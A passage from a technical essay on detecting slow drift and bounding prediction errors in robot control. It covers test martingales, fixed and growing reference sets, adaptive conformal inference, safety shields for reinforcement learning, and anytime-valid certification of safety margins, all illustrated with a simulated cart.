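For δ = 0.001 this is about 260 steps, by which time the mean has moved by 0.26 standard deviations. For δ = 0.0001 it is about 1,200 steps, or one minute, and the mean has moved by only 0.12 standard deviations, which is a quarter of a millimetre on the cart. Small, consistent deviations add up to strong evidence if the sceptic compares them with the right baseline.

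Now suppose she compares each error only with the previous 250, as the monitor on the forecasting streams did. The errors in this window are 125 steps old on average, so the visible offset levels off at about 125δ once the window is full of drifting errors. For δ = 0.0001, the offset is 0.0125. The growth rate is 0.0125²/2 ≈ 0.00008 per step, and the alarm takes about 38,000 steps. By then the mean has moved by 3.8 standard deviations, or 7.6 mm.

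A reference set that keeps growing lies between these cases. If it is empty when the drift begins, its average error has always drifted half as far as the newest error. The sceptic therefore sees half the offset and gains a quarter as much per step, which makes the wait 4^(1/3) ≈ 1.6 times as long.

| Baseline | Steps to alarm, δ = 0.001 | Mean moved by | Steps to alarm, δ = 0.0001 | Mean moved by |
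|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original distribution, known exactly | 260 | 0.26 | 1,200 | 0.12 |
| All errors since the drift began | 420 | 0.42 | 1,900 | 0.19 |
| Last 250 errors | 500 | 0.5 | 38,000 | 3.8 |

When the baseline is the original distribution, a drift ten times slower takes 4.6 times as long to detect, so the machine has moved less by the time of the alarm. With a sliding window, detection takes up to 100 times as long, so the slower the drift, the worse the machine's condition at the alarm. The figures for the window are also optimistic, because the average of 250 errors has a standard error of 0.063, five times the offset that the sceptic is supposed to exploit.

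A growing reference set does surprisingly little harm here because the drift never stops. If the drift levels off, the evidence fades as it does after a sudden change, and a test martingale that hasn't raised an alarm by then may never raise one.

Sliding windows helped on the forecasting streams, where scaling the errors by their recent size prevented many alarms, probably by hiding slow changes in error size. But no sliding window can distinguish a harmless seasonal change from bearing wear if both take a month. An engineer who shortens the window to avoid alarms from the seasonal change also gives up detecting the wear.

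### Models that learn the drift

Refitting the dynamics model online has the same effect as a sliding window, even if the monitor's own baseline never changes. If the cart's model keeps correcting its predictions by the average error of the last 250 steps, the slow drift leaves an offset in its errors that settles at 0.0125. Testing these errors against N(0, 1) again takes about 38,000 steps. Ranking them gives even less evidence of the drift, because the offset stays constant after the first 250 steps and the errors from then on look exchangeable.

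This may be fine for the controller, since its predictions are off by only 0.025 mm. But if the drift comes from a bearing that will eventually seize, the monitor should raise an alarm even though the predictions are accurate. The evidence of drift is now in the model's parameters instead of its errors, in this example as the total correction since the first day. The engineer can recover that evidence by monitoring a frozen copy of the original model, as on the forecasting streams, unless the drift stays inside the uncertainty set she tests against.

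### A fixed reference set and its penalty

Engineers rarely know the original error distribution exactly, but they can record a sample from it. In *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) compare every new score with a fixed reference set of n scores from healthy operation. New scores never join this set, so drift cannot contaminate it.

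The sampling error in the reference scores is the same at every step, so a sceptic can learn to exploit it. Let p̂ be the share of the n reference scores at or below the new score. If the reference scores happen to be slightly low, healthy scores give a p̂ that averages slightly more than one half. With a typical sampling error, a sceptic who has learned the direction and size of this bias increases her log-wealth by about 1/(2n) per step, and her wealth reaches 20 after about 6n steps. For n = 1,000, the cart's monitor would raise a false alarm after about five minutes. Betting against a transition table estimated from n moves exploits the same kind of error and also takes about 6n steps.

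Shaer and colleagues therefore charge for every bet. The sceptic chooses a stake η between −1 and 1, positive if she expects high scores, and her wealth is multiplied by

1 + κ(η(p̂ − ½) − |η|ε).

Here ε is a bound on the sampling error, and κ = 1/(½ + ε) keeps the factor from becoming negative. In the simplest version,

ε = √(log(2/β)/(2n)),

where β is the chance that the bound fails. For n = 1,000 and β = 0.1, ε is about 0.039. A full bet on high scores then pays 1.67 if p̂ = 0.9, 0.93 if p̂ = 0.5 and 0.19 if p̂ = 0.1.

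To see why this is fair, let F be the true distribution function of healthy scores. For a healthy score X, F(X) averages one half. If the bound holds, p̂ is always within ε of F(X), so its average is within ε of one half. The sceptic's expected gain from the first term is therefore at most |η|ε, and the charge cancels it.

The resulting *conditional conformal test martingale* is a test supermartingale whenever the reference set satisfies the bound. Over all reference sets, the false-alarm probability is at most α + (1 − α)β. With the common settings α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, this limit is 14.5% rather than 5%, though the actual rate in simulations is far lower.

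The charge also creates a dead zone. A shift of μ standard deviations in Gaussian scores moves the average of p̂ by about 0.28μ, so with 1,000 reference scores, betting on a shift below about 0.14 standard deviations typically earns less than the charge. In the slow drift with δ = 0.0001, the mean takes about 1,400 steps to leave this zone. A sceptic who always places the best bet from then on raises the alarm after about 2,600 steps in total, compared with 1,200 if she knew the original distribution. This is still much faster than the sliding window, which takes 38,000 steps.

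### What a limited reference set cannot reveal

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid the charge by working out exactly how a fixed reference set makes the ranks dependent. The n reference scores divide the line into n + 1 gaps, and nobody knows how likely a healthy score is to fall into each. Every score that lands in a gap suggests that the gap is a likely one. If N of the first t − 1 scores fell into a particular gap, the next healthy score falls there with probability

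(1 + N)/(n + t).

With nine reference scores, for example, the first new score lands in each of the ten gaps with probability 1/10. If it lands in the top gap, the next score lands there with probability 2/11. The sceptic bets against these probabilities, which hold for every continuous distribution of scores. Her wealth is an ordinary test martingale, so the false-alarm probability is at most α, with no added β.

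However, shifted scores can still become the new normal when the reference set is fixed. As they accumulate in certain gaps, the formula predicts more of them there, and the expected signal shrinks to (n + 1)/(n + t) of its original size. With 1,000 reference scores, it halves after about 1,000 steps.

No cleverer bet can avoid this entirely. As in the limit that Saha and Ramdas proved for early changes, a machine that shifted right after calibration produces the same stream as one that has always behaved this way. Kuang and Xia conclude that only the n calibration scores can distinguish the two. If the false-alarm bound has to hold for every distribution, and the scores are Gaussian with a constant shift of μ standard deviations, the probability of ever raising an alarm at α = 0.05 is at most

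Φ(√n·|μ| − 1.645),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For a shift of 0.12, the point at which the well-informed sceptic detected the slow drift, the limit is 60% with 250 calibration scores and 98% with 1,000. It applies to growing and fixed reference sets alike, and to monitors that run forever. A drift that continues can still be detected, because the newer scores also differ from the earlier ones in the stream.

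They also prove that a test's power cannot exceed α if its false-alarm bound holds for every individual reference set, whatever the distribution. Conditional martingales avoid this limit only because they allow the bound to fail for a fraction β of reference sets.

Kuang and Xia reran nine simulations by Shaer and colleagues, three of them with gradual drift, using 1,000 reference scores and 1,000 repetitions. Their method needed 10% to 23% fewer observations than the conditional martingale to detect the change in 80% of runs, and 10% to 42% fewer than a standard conformal martingale with a growing reference set.

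A growing reference set can also work better than a small fixed one. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* includes a test on photographs with a reference set of 100 clean images and ε of about 0.14. After 8,000 further clean images, the standard martingale had collected thousands of clean scores, and it detected every corruption within 2,000 images. The two conditional detectors missed 8% and 9% of the corruptions, and changes in brightness were often too small to outweigh the correction for ε. An engineer could similarly extend the reference set for as long as she has independent reasons to trust the machine, for instance until the first inspection, and then freeze it.

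### Learning the bet without tuning

The sceptic still has to choose η. Shaer and colleagues adjust it step by step with an optimisation algorithm that needs several settings, including a limit on the stake, a threshold below which the sceptic doesn't bet, and a warm-up period. The threshold protects her wealth while the machine is healthy but delays her first bets after a change.

The newer detector in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* treats the choice as an investment problem. The sceptic divides her wealth among cash, a full bet on high scores and a full bet on low scores. For example, holding 70% in cash and 30% in the bet on high scores gives the payoff for η = 0.3. She can use Thomas Cover's 1991 *universal portfolio*, which spreads the money over all fixed divisions and lets each share grow on its own. After m steps, her log-wealth is at most log(2m + 1) below that of the best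 fixed division.

To handle late changes, the detector starts a new universal portfolio at every step and gives it a fixed share of the initial capital. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas analysed weighted restarts of this kind for sudden changes. The user sets only α and β.

The protection reduces log-wealth. After 4,000 healthy steps, the restart can reduce it by up to about 13, and learning the bet over the next 100 steps can reduce it by up to another 5. Each reduction is larger than the log-wealth of 3.0 needed for an alarm, but the delays in the simulations were moderate.

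### The tests with gradual drift

In these simulations, the reference set held 2,000 draws from N(0, 1). Each stream began with up to 4,000 healthy scores, and then the mean rose by 0.015, 0.03 or 0.05 at every step until the stream ended at step 4,500. Each configuration had 100 runs, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.1. The table gives the median number of steps from the start of the drift to the alarm.

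| Drift per step | Healthy steps before | Restarting portfolio | Conditional martingale | Standard martingale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 0 | 65 | 64 | 67 |
| 0.015 | 600 | 81 | 98 | 104 |
| 0.015 | 4,000 | 88 | 179 | 197 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 41 | 43 | 47 |
| 0.03 | 600 | 56 | 70 | 77 |
| 0.03 | 4,000 | 60 | 142 | 161 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 31 | 33 | 38 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 44 | 57 | 64 |
| 0.05 | 4,000 | 47 | 126 | 146 |

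Every method detected every drift, and in the configurations shown, none raised a false alarm before the drift in more than one of 100 runs. On 100 separate streams without change, the standard martingale raised two false alarms and the other two methods raised none.

The three methods detected the drift almost equally fast when it began immediately. When it began after 4,000 healthy steps, the restarting portfolio was 2.0 to 2.7 times as fast as the conditional martingale. Replacing the growing reference set with a fixed one had a much smaller effect. The conditional martingale, which uses the fixed set, was only 3 to 5 steps ahead of the standard one without a healthy period, and 18 to 20 steps ahead after 4,000 healthy steps. Most of the delay came from the optimisation algorithm, which had reduced its bets to almost nothing during the healthy period and needed many steps to raise them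 again.

At the slowest drift without a healthy period, the restarting portfolio needed 65 steps, while a sceptic who knew when the drift began and which constant stake would earn the most by the end of the stream needed 76. Her stake suited the large deviations later in the stream but was too bold for the small ones at the beginning. Against a drift, the stake should grow with the deviation, and the portfolio's does so because the bolder divisions gradually earn a larger share of the wealth. But the published bounds on the portfolio's delay cover only a jump to a fixed new distribution, so no theorem explains these results.

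The tests also provide little evidence about truly slow drift. On the cart, 0.015 standard deviations per step is 0.6 mm per second. When the drift began after 4,000 healthy steps, the mean had moved by 1.3 standard deviations at the median alarm with the restarting portfolio and by 3.0 with the standard martingale. In the streams without a healthy period, the mean ended up 67 standard deviations away at the slowest rate, a shift no monitor could miss. The slower rate in the idealised calculation, 0.0001, is 150 times lower than 0.015. At such rates, the size of the reference set and the charge ε should matter much more than they did here.

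The restarting portfolio's memory use limits how slow a drift it can follow. Its fast version needs 7.8 gigabytes for 12,000 steps, and a computer with 32 gigabytes can handle roughly 20,000 steps, which the cart takes in 17 minutes. The simpler version needs less memory, but its computing time grows with the cube of the number of steps.

For slow drift, the engineer can get around this by testing fewer errors. If the monitor uses one error per second instead of twenty, 20,000 tested errors cover more than five hours. A sudden fault would then take about twenty times as long to detect. The delay grows less for slow drift because the mean moves twenty times as far between tested errors. In the idealised calculation with δ = 0.0001, the alarm comes after 165 seconds instead of 61, which is 2.7 times as long. The longer gaps also weaken the dependence between neighbouring errors, which helps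 because the fixed-reference methods assume the errors are independent.

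## A safety shield whose prediction regions adapt online

An alarm signals to the engineer that the dynamics have changed, but it doesn't determine how far the controller should stay from the next obstacle. To set that distance, many controllers plan with a *prediction region*, a set around the predicted next state that should contain the true state with a stated frequency, such as 90% of the time. *Online conformal prediction* widens this region when the model's errors grow and narrows it when they shrink. It doesn't raise alarms, and its guarantee applies to the long-run share of *misses*, the steps on which the true state falls outside the region.

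### A rule that corrects its own miss rate

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the best-known version, *adaptive conformal inference*. At step t, the region contains every next state whose nonconformity score is at most the 1 − α(t) quantile of a set of past scores. If α(t) = 0.1, for example, the region reaches as far as 90% of the past errors did. Once the true state has arrived, the rule sets

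α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − miss),

where "miss" is 1 or 0, γ is a step size, and α is now the target miss rate instead of a false-alarm probability. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.009, which widens the next region, and a hit raises it by 0.001. One miss in ten steps leaves it unchanged.

The proof of the guarantee needs no assumption about the data. When α(t) falls below 0, the region becomes the whole space, so the next step can't be a miss and α(t) rises again. When α(t) exceeds 1, the region is empty, the next step must be a miss, and α(t) falls. No step changes it by as much as γ, so it always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Now add up the updates over T steps with M misses. The intermediate values cancel, which leaves

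α(T+1) = α(1) + γ(αT − M).

Rearranging gives M/T − α = (α(1) − α(T+1))/(γT), so the average miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ)/(γT).

For α = α(1) = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, this bound is 0.091 after 1,000 steps and about 0.009 after 10,000. It is this wide because it also covers having too few misses. The limit on too many is tighter. Since α(T+1) is at least −γ, the number of misses can exceed αT by at most (α(1) + γ)/γ = 11. After 1,000 steps there have therefore been between 9 and 111 misses, however the cart and its track behave.

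The rule works well on data where a fixed region fails. Gibbs and Candès used it with γ = 0.005 to predict stock price volatility. For Fannie Mae, a US mortgage company, a version with constant α(t) failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version's coverage over two-year windows stayed close to 90%.

### What a correct average leaves open

A rule that ignores the data can have the same guarantee. For a target miss rate of 10%, it outputs an unbounded region nine times, then an empty one, and repeats. Its miss count never differs from 10% of the steps by more than 0.9, so it easily satisfies the bound. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a rule of this kind, and *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes one as a baseline with "perfect validity but practically useless set predictions".

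Adaptive conformal inference also resorts to unbounded regions when it has to. Suppose it ranks the cart's errors against 1,000 fixed calibration errors, and a fault triples the noise. Even the largest calibration error is now too small a bound, and errors exceed it about 27% of the time. The rule can bring the average back to 10% only by making the region unbounded on more than half of all steps. A controller that has to avoid a wall can do nothing with such a region. (Calibration scores that include recent errors reduce the problem, at the price of a delay.)

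Misses can also cluster when the cart's errors grow. If the cart spends an hour on a smooth floor where its errors are half their usual size, α(t) settles near 0.41 and the region shrinks to half its width. When the cart returns to the ordinary floor, 41% of its errors fall outside the region at first, and it accumulates about 31 more misses than the target allows before the region recovers. The rule permits up to 46 misses in a row, or 2.3 seconds of driving with a wrong error bound. The average miss rate still stays close to 10% because it includes the hour on the smooth floor.

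For arbitrary data, guarantees can hold only on average across steps; *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) notes that a guarantee for each single step is impossible. Under stronger assumptions, Gibbs and Candès bound how far the miss probability at a given step typically lies from the target, but the bound is useful only if the distribution changes slowly.

Even on a healthy machine, the miss probability doesn't settle at 10%. A fixed region with exactly that miss probability would have about 1,000 misses in 10,000 independent steps, with a standard deviation of 30. The adaptive rule allows at most 1,011, so it has to correct for chance by widening the region after an unlucky run and narrowing it after a lucky one. In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove that for any rule that keeps the excess of misses below a constant on every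 data stream, the total deviation of the miss probability from its target can grow in proportion to T, even when the data are independent. Ordinary conformal prediction keeps this total to the order of √T. A rule can match that only if it lets the excess grow at least as fast as √T. Gui and colleagues match it by running ordinary conformal prediction and intervening only when the excess would otherwise pass its limit. The total deviation of adaptive conformal inference grows faster than √T, even with steps that shrink over time.

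### The shield

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand et al., 2025) uses adaptive prediction regions to protect simulated robots. Friction, mass, damping, inertia and gravity change from one episode to the next, and the robot can't observe them. A *policy* trained by trial and error proposes actions, and the *shield* filters out those that look dangerous.

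The shield's predictor is a *function encoder*, which writes the next state as a weighted sum

b₁g₁(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a)

of functions of the current state s and action a. The functions are neural networks, trained beforehand on 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps and then frozen. Only the weights b₁ to b_k adapt, by a least-squares fit to transitions from the current episode. The policy also receives these weights, as a summary of the present dynamics.

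Near an obstacle, the shield works as follows:

1. It checks the current distance to the obstacle. If no single step could use up the distance that is left, the policy's action goes ahead.
2. Otherwise the policy proposes several actions, and the predictor computes the next state for each.
3. The shield takes the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle, subtracts the required safe distance and then subtracts 2Γ, where Γ is the current radius of the prediction region. The result is the action's safety score.
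4. It picks at random among the best actions with a positive score. If there are none, it takes the action with the highest score.

The factor of 2 is there because the predicted positions of the robot and the obstacle may each be off by Γ. With a safe distance of 0.3 m and Γ = 0.05 m, an action passes if the predicted distance exceeds 0.4 m. After a run of large errors, Γ grows and the robot keeps further from the obstacle.

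### Is the per-step safety proved or assumed?

Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

δ + ε(1 − δ),

where δ is the target miss rate of the region, 2% in their experiments, and ε is the long-run share of steps on which the shield finds no safe action. The proof starts from the premise that at every step the prediction error is at most Γ with probability at least 1 − δ. The adaptive rule doesn't supply this. It fixes the average share of misses, and the miss probability at a particular step can be anything. The theorem lists the premise among its assumptions, and the proof sketch adds that the region has to stay calibrated over time, but the detailed proof then treats it as something that conformal prediction provides.

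A slightly weaker version of the published long-run bound holds without the premise. Under the other assumptions, a step can be unsafe only if the error exceeded Γ or the shield found no safe action. Counting both kinds of step gives a long-run rate of unsafe steps of at most δ + ε, without needing a probability for any single step. But the claim that a particular action is safe with probability 98% can't be recovered this way.

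The bound is useful only if ε is small. When Γ is unbounded, no action has a positive score, so an unbounded region that prevents a miss can instead leave that step without a safe action. With the rule that ignores the data and a target of 2%, ε would be 98% and the bound would be almost useless.

The average miss rate can also be on target while the rate near danger is much higher. In the experiments, the robot was close enough to danger for the full check on 7% to 29% of steps. If misses occur on 2% of all steps, the target rate, and all of them happen during full checks, the miss rate during those checks is between 7% and 28%. This is an extreme case, but prediction errors could well be larger near obstacles, where the robot brakes and turns.

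The rule also restarts in every episode. During the first 100 steps, the shield collects calibration errors and doesn't apply the region. The hidden parameters have just changed, so the robot has the least information about its own dynamics while it lacks the region's protection.

### What the shield achieved

The tests used Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which a simple point robot or a car has to reach a goal, press a button, push an object or drive in a circle without entering forbidden areas. Kwon and colleagues compared their method with six established algorithms for safe reinforcement learning, and gave those algorithms the true hidden parameters. For the final test, they drew the parameters from outside the training range, down to 15% or up to 250% of normal, and added obstacles to most tasks. Their method consistently had one of the best combinations of high reward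 and few violations. Two of the six algorithms, CPO and Saute, also had few violations in this test but earned less reward.

The full method combines the shield with a change to training that discourages the policy from choosing actions with high expected long-term cost. To help separate the two effects, the table gives the percentage of unsafe steps at the end of training, starting from PPO-Lag, a standard algorithm that penalises violations. The last column is a range because the number of proposed actions varied from 5 to 50.

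| Robot and task | PPO-Lag | With changed training | With changed training and shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 3.35 | 2.79 | 2.60–2.86 |
| Point, button | 2.94 | 2.44 | 2.67–3.12 |
| Point, push | 1.15 | 0.59 | 0.82–1.27 |
| Point, circle | 13.38 | 2.15 | 2.03–4.25 |
| Car, goal | 3.36 | 3.60 | 3.43–3.79 |
| Car, button | 3.58 | 3.78 | 2.64–3.35 |
| Car, push | 1.14 | 0.99 | 1.01–1.48 |
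| Car, circle | 2.57 | 1.74 | 0.93–1.49 |

The shield brought a clear additional gain in only two of the eight tasks, both with the car. The large improvement in the point robot's circle task came from the changed training. With another base algorithm, RCPO, the full method had fewer violations than RCPO alone in 19 of 32 comparisons. Each figure is an average over three training runs, often with a wide spread, so small differences are weak evidence. The results showed no pattern across the numbers of proposed actions. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to large prediction errors, since the shield still ranks actions by wrong predictions even when the region is wide.

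Several rates are above 2% even with the shield. The theorem allows this if the shield sometimes finds no safe action. For a rate of 3.5%, for example, the shield would have to find no safe action on at least 1.5% of steps, unless one of the other assumptions fails. Episodes took 5% to 45% longer to run with the shield.

### Regions for a whole planning horizon

A controller that plans half a second ahead needs an error bound for the whole half second. In *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, Cherenson and Panagou (2026) provide one for a drone whose model keeps adapting in flight. They want to bound the *disturbance*, the difference between the drone's true acceleration and the one its model predicts. The drone measures its position and velocity but not its acceleration, so it never observes the disturbance directly.

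Their score is the accumulated effect of the disturbance. Over the past horizon, they compare the actual change in the state with the change that the model predicts, for every sub-interval, and take the largest discrepancy. A score for the next horizon becomes available only once that horizon is over. With ten control steps per horizon, they therefore keep ten separate thresholds and use them in turn, so that each threshold receives its result just before its next use. Each follows the adaptive rule in a form that moves the threshold q itself:

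q ← q + η(miss − α),

where η is the step size.

A short, violent gust can have a small accumulated effect, so a bound on that effect does not bound the disturbance at each moment. Cherenson and Panagou therefore assume that the disturbance changes at a rate of at most L. A disturbance that peaks at D needs at least D/L seconds to fade, and in that time its accumulated effect is at least D²/(2L). So if the accumulated effect is at most q, the peak is at most √(2Lq). They use another formula if the horizon is too short for the disturbance to fade. The bound √(2Lq) is conservative. With L = 4 m/s³, q = 0.1 m/s and a horizon of half a second, it is 0.89 m/s², more than four times the steady disturbance that would accumulate to q over that horizon.

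The theorem guarantees that, in the long run, the drone stays safe throughout at least 1 − α of all horizons. The bound is "multi-step" in that it covers every moment of a horizon at once, but with α = 0.1, one horizon in ten may still fail. Successive horizons share most of their length, so a single gust can cause ten misses in a row, and a miss at one threshold does not widen the other nine. The theorem also assumes that the controller always has a safe action available for the current error bound, which becomes harder to satisfy as the bound grows.

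In a simulation, the drone had five seconds to fly between obstacles in changing wind, with a target coverage of 90%.

| Version | Time the bound held | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Learning model, adaptive bound | 98.77% | Passed through the narrow gap |
| Frozen model, adaptive bound | 94.0% | Bound too wide to enter the gap |
| Disturbance observer instead of the adaptive bound | 50% | Hit an obstacle |

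The long-run theorem explains little of the high coverage, because at 20 control steps per second each of the ten thresholds receives only about nine updates in five seconds. The cautious conversion probably contributes more. The simulated wind also included random noise that jumps from moment to moment, which technically violates the limit on the disturbance's rate of change.

### An alarm from misses

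To get a valid alarm from misses, the engineer freezes the region. She computes it once from healthy data and doesn't change it afterwards. The null hypothesis is that, given everything known before the step, the probability of a miss is at most α. The sceptic picks a stake λ between 0 and 1/α, and each step multiplies her wealth by

1 + λ(miss − α).

If a miss has probability p, the expected factor is 1 + λ(p − α), which is at most 1 when p ≤ α. Her wealth is then a test supermartingale, so an alarm raised when it reaches 20 has a false-alarm probability of at most 5%.

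With α = 0.1 and λ = 2, a miss multiplies her wealth by 2.8 and a hit by 0.8. The best stake is (p − α)/(α(1 − α)). For the cart, it leads to these waits:

| True miss rate | Best stake λ | Steps to alarm | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.22 | 1,420 | 71 |
| 15% | 0.56 | 245 | 12 |
| 20% | 1.11 | 67 | 3.4 |
| 30% | 2.22 | 19 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 4.44 | 6 | 0.3 |

The errors don't have to be exchangeable, because the null hypothesis limits each miss probability separately. But the engineer must make sure that the limit holds on a healthy machine. A region that contains 90% of 1,000 healthy errors has a true miss rate of 10%, give or take about one percentage point, so half the time the true rate is above 10%, in which case the sceptic will eventually win. If the engineer tests against 12% instead, the chance that the true rate exceeds the limit drops to about 2%, if the calibration errors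 were independent. The limit must also hold in every situation. If the region misses a healthy cart's errors 5% of the time at low speed and 30% at high speed, it needs a larger radius at high speed.

For regions that cover a whole horizon, she can test every tenth one so that the tested horizons don't overlap. On the drone, that would be one test every half second. If the regions missed on 30% of horizons instead of 10%, the alarm would take about ten seconds to go off.

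### Why the region has to stay frozen

The same bet on an adapting region can raise a false alarm. If the cart is healthy and the past scores give exact quantiles, the probability of a miss at step t is α(t), not α. With γ = 0.01, α(t) varies around 0.1 with a standard deviation of about 0.02, because the rule keeps adjusting to chance hits and misses. A sceptic who can see α(t) bets only when it is above 0.1. Her log-wealth grows by roughly γ/8 per step, and her wealth reaches 20 after about two minutes.

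She could give up this advantage and keep her stake λ constant, but then she would rarely detect real faults. Since log(1 + x) ≤ x, her log-wealth is at most λ times the excess of misses over the target, and the rule limits that excess to 11. A burst of misses may still trigger an alarm. If it doesn't, the region widens and the miss rate returns to 10%. With λ = 1, she then loses about 3% of her wealth per step, however badly the model now predicts.

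Suppose a failing bearing doubles the cart's noise. With a frozen region of ±3.3 mm, 41% of errors are misses from then on, and the best bet raises an alarm after about nine steps. The adapting region grows to ±6.6 mm, and the total number of misses exceeds what the usual 10% rate would produce by only about ten. After that, the hit-and-miss record looks like that of a healthy cart. The controller sensibly keeps a larger distance from obstacles, but nobody learns that the bearing is failing. The engineer could watch the width of the region, but there is no bound on how often it widens by chance on a healthy machine.

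The controller can use the adapting region while the monitor runs its test martingale on the frozen one. This adds one comparison per step. If the model also keeps learning, the monitor needs a frozen copy of it too, because refitting can absorb the drift that the monitor is meant to detect.

The shield needs a different choice because its hidden parameters are supposed to change between episodes. Freezing the function encoder's weights would make ordinary changes in friction look like faults. The engineer could let the weights adapt and freeze only Γ, at a value large enough for all the dynamics in the training range. An alarm would then mean that the encoder can't predict the robot's current dynamics well enough.

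The sceptic may also choose when to bet. If she bets only on steps with a full safety check, she tests whether the 2% limit holds close to obstacles. In the extreme case where the miss rate there is 28%, she needs about six such steps to raise an alarm, even though the miss rate over all steps is exactly 2%.

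## Testing only what the controller relies on

A model can be wrong in ways that do not threaten safety. If the cart is rolling towards a buffer stop at the end of its track and brakes harder than the model predicts, it stops early. A test of the whole transition law will eventually raise an alarm anyway. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) tests only how far safety falls below its predicted value.

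They measure safety with a *control barrier function* h, which assigns each state a number that is zero or more if the state is safe. For the cart, h could be the distance to the buffer stop minus the braking distance. The controller must ensure that

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state),

so each step may use up at most a share γ of the remaining safety. A cart that starts safe and always meets this condition stays safe.

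When the controller chooses an action, it has only a prediction of the next state. A *safety filter* therefore requires the predicted h to exceed the limit by at least a *robustness margin* c, and changes the proposed action as little as possible to meet this requirement. For example, with γ = 0.25 and h = 400 mm, the next h must be at least 300 mm, so with a margin of 4 mm the filter allows only actions with a predicted h of at least 304 mm.

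The *barrier loss* is the predicted h after the step minus the actual h, or zero if the actual value is higher. If the filter predicted 304 mm and the cart ends up at 301 mm, the loss is 3 mm. If the loss is at most the margin, the true state meets the condition. The loss ignores errors in the safe direction, but it counts a 5 mm shortfall the same whether the buffer stop is near or far.

Large margins restrict the controller. A cart can stand still only where h − c ≥ (1 − γ)h, or equivalently h ≥ c/γ. With γ = 0.25, a margin of 10 mm keeps the cart at least 40 mm from the edge of the safe region, while a margin of 4 mm lets it get as close as 16 mm.

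### Presuming the margin too small

The *exceedance risk* of a margin is the probability that the next loss will exceed the margin, given everything known once the controller has chosen its action. The null hypothesis is that this risk is at least α at every step, so the margin counts as too small until the null is rejected. In earlier sections, the null hypothesis was instead that there was no fault, and the monitors tested for evidence of one.

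The bet is the earlier bet on too many misses with its sign reversed. Each step multiplies the sceptic's wealth by

1 + λ(α − exceedance),

where "exceedance" is 1 if the loss was larger than the margin and 0 otherwise. In the example that Trakas and colleagues give, α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, so a safe step multiplies wealth by 1.05 and an exceedance by 0.55. After 62 safe steps in a row, wealth is 1.05⁶² ≈ 20.6, which passes the threshold of 20 and certifies the margin at an error level of 5%. One exceedance costs as much as about 12 safe steps earn.

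The growth-rate formula gives these approximate waits:

| True exceedance risk | Steps with λ = 0.5 | Steps with the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62 | 29 |
| 2% | 84 | 58 |
| 5% | 182 | 179 |
| 7% | 850 | 542 |
| 8% | no finite estimate | 1,260 |

No valid test could certify the margin in fewer than 29 steps. If the risk is exactly 10%, there is a 5.2% chance of seeing no exceedance in 28 steps, so accepting the margin on that evidence would break the 5% limit. Stricter risk limits require proportionally more data. Showing that the risk is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 steps without an exceedance, or two and a half minutes on the cart.

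Trakas and colleagues average the wealth over several values of λ and test seven candidate margins at once without needing a stricter threshold. A larger margin has no more exceedances than a smaller one, so its wealth is always at least as high. In the proof, they track the wealth of the largest margin that has been too small at every step so far. This margin can only shrink over time, and switching to a smaller one never increases the wealth, so the tracked wealth is a test supermartingale. A false certification requires this wealth to cross the threshold, which happens with probability at most 5%.

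### Why the controller may influence the data

The margin affects the action, the action affects the loss, and the losses determine which margin the controller uses next. Such feedback breaks the exchangeability that conformal p-values need, but it doesn't harm this bet. If p is the exceedance risk given the past and the chosen action, the expected factor is

1 + λ(α − p),

which is at most 1 whenever p ≥ α. The null hypothesis says that p ≥ α at every step, so the bet is unfavourable whatever action the controller chose and why.

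Suppose the controller slows down when a margin is close to certification. If the risk stays above 10% even at low speed, the probability of ever certifying the margin is still at most 5%. If slowing down reduces the risk to 2%, the null hypothesis is false and the certificate is correct. But the certificate is based on slow driving, so the margin may be too small once the cart speeds up.

### What a certificate says

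A certificate establishes only that the risk was below α at *some* step before certification, because the claim it refutes is that the risk was at least α at *every* step. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the chosen error level, this holds for all certified margins. The certificate doesn't identify the step or bound the current risk.

Trakas and colleagues illustrate the difference with simulated daily stock losses and a risk limit of 5%. The test certified a margin of 2.3% on day 725, after 21 exceedances. The risk was below the limit on that day but later rose above it again.

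A controller needs a bound on the present risk. Trakas and colleagues therefore use two limits, for example α = 25% for the test and α₀ = 30% for driving. The difference of five percentage points is a buffer for any increase in risk since the unidentified step at which it was low. They assume a known bound on this increase, of the form

L₁ × (change in state) + L₂ × (change in action) + drift,

where the last term covers changes in the disturbances, such as wind or a wearing bearing. Since nobody knows at which step the risk was low, the controller computes the bound for every step of the test and takes the largest value. It may use the margin only while this value fits into the buffer. New tests start at regular intervals so that fresh certificates can replace expired ones, and they share the total error level δ.

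The controller uses a maximum margin until the first certificate arrives and whenever no certificate is usable. Trakas and colleagues assume that losses never exceed this margin and that the filter can always find an action that satisfies it. The tests therefore serve only to reduce the margin from a value already assumed to be safe.

### What drift does to the buffer and the safe margin

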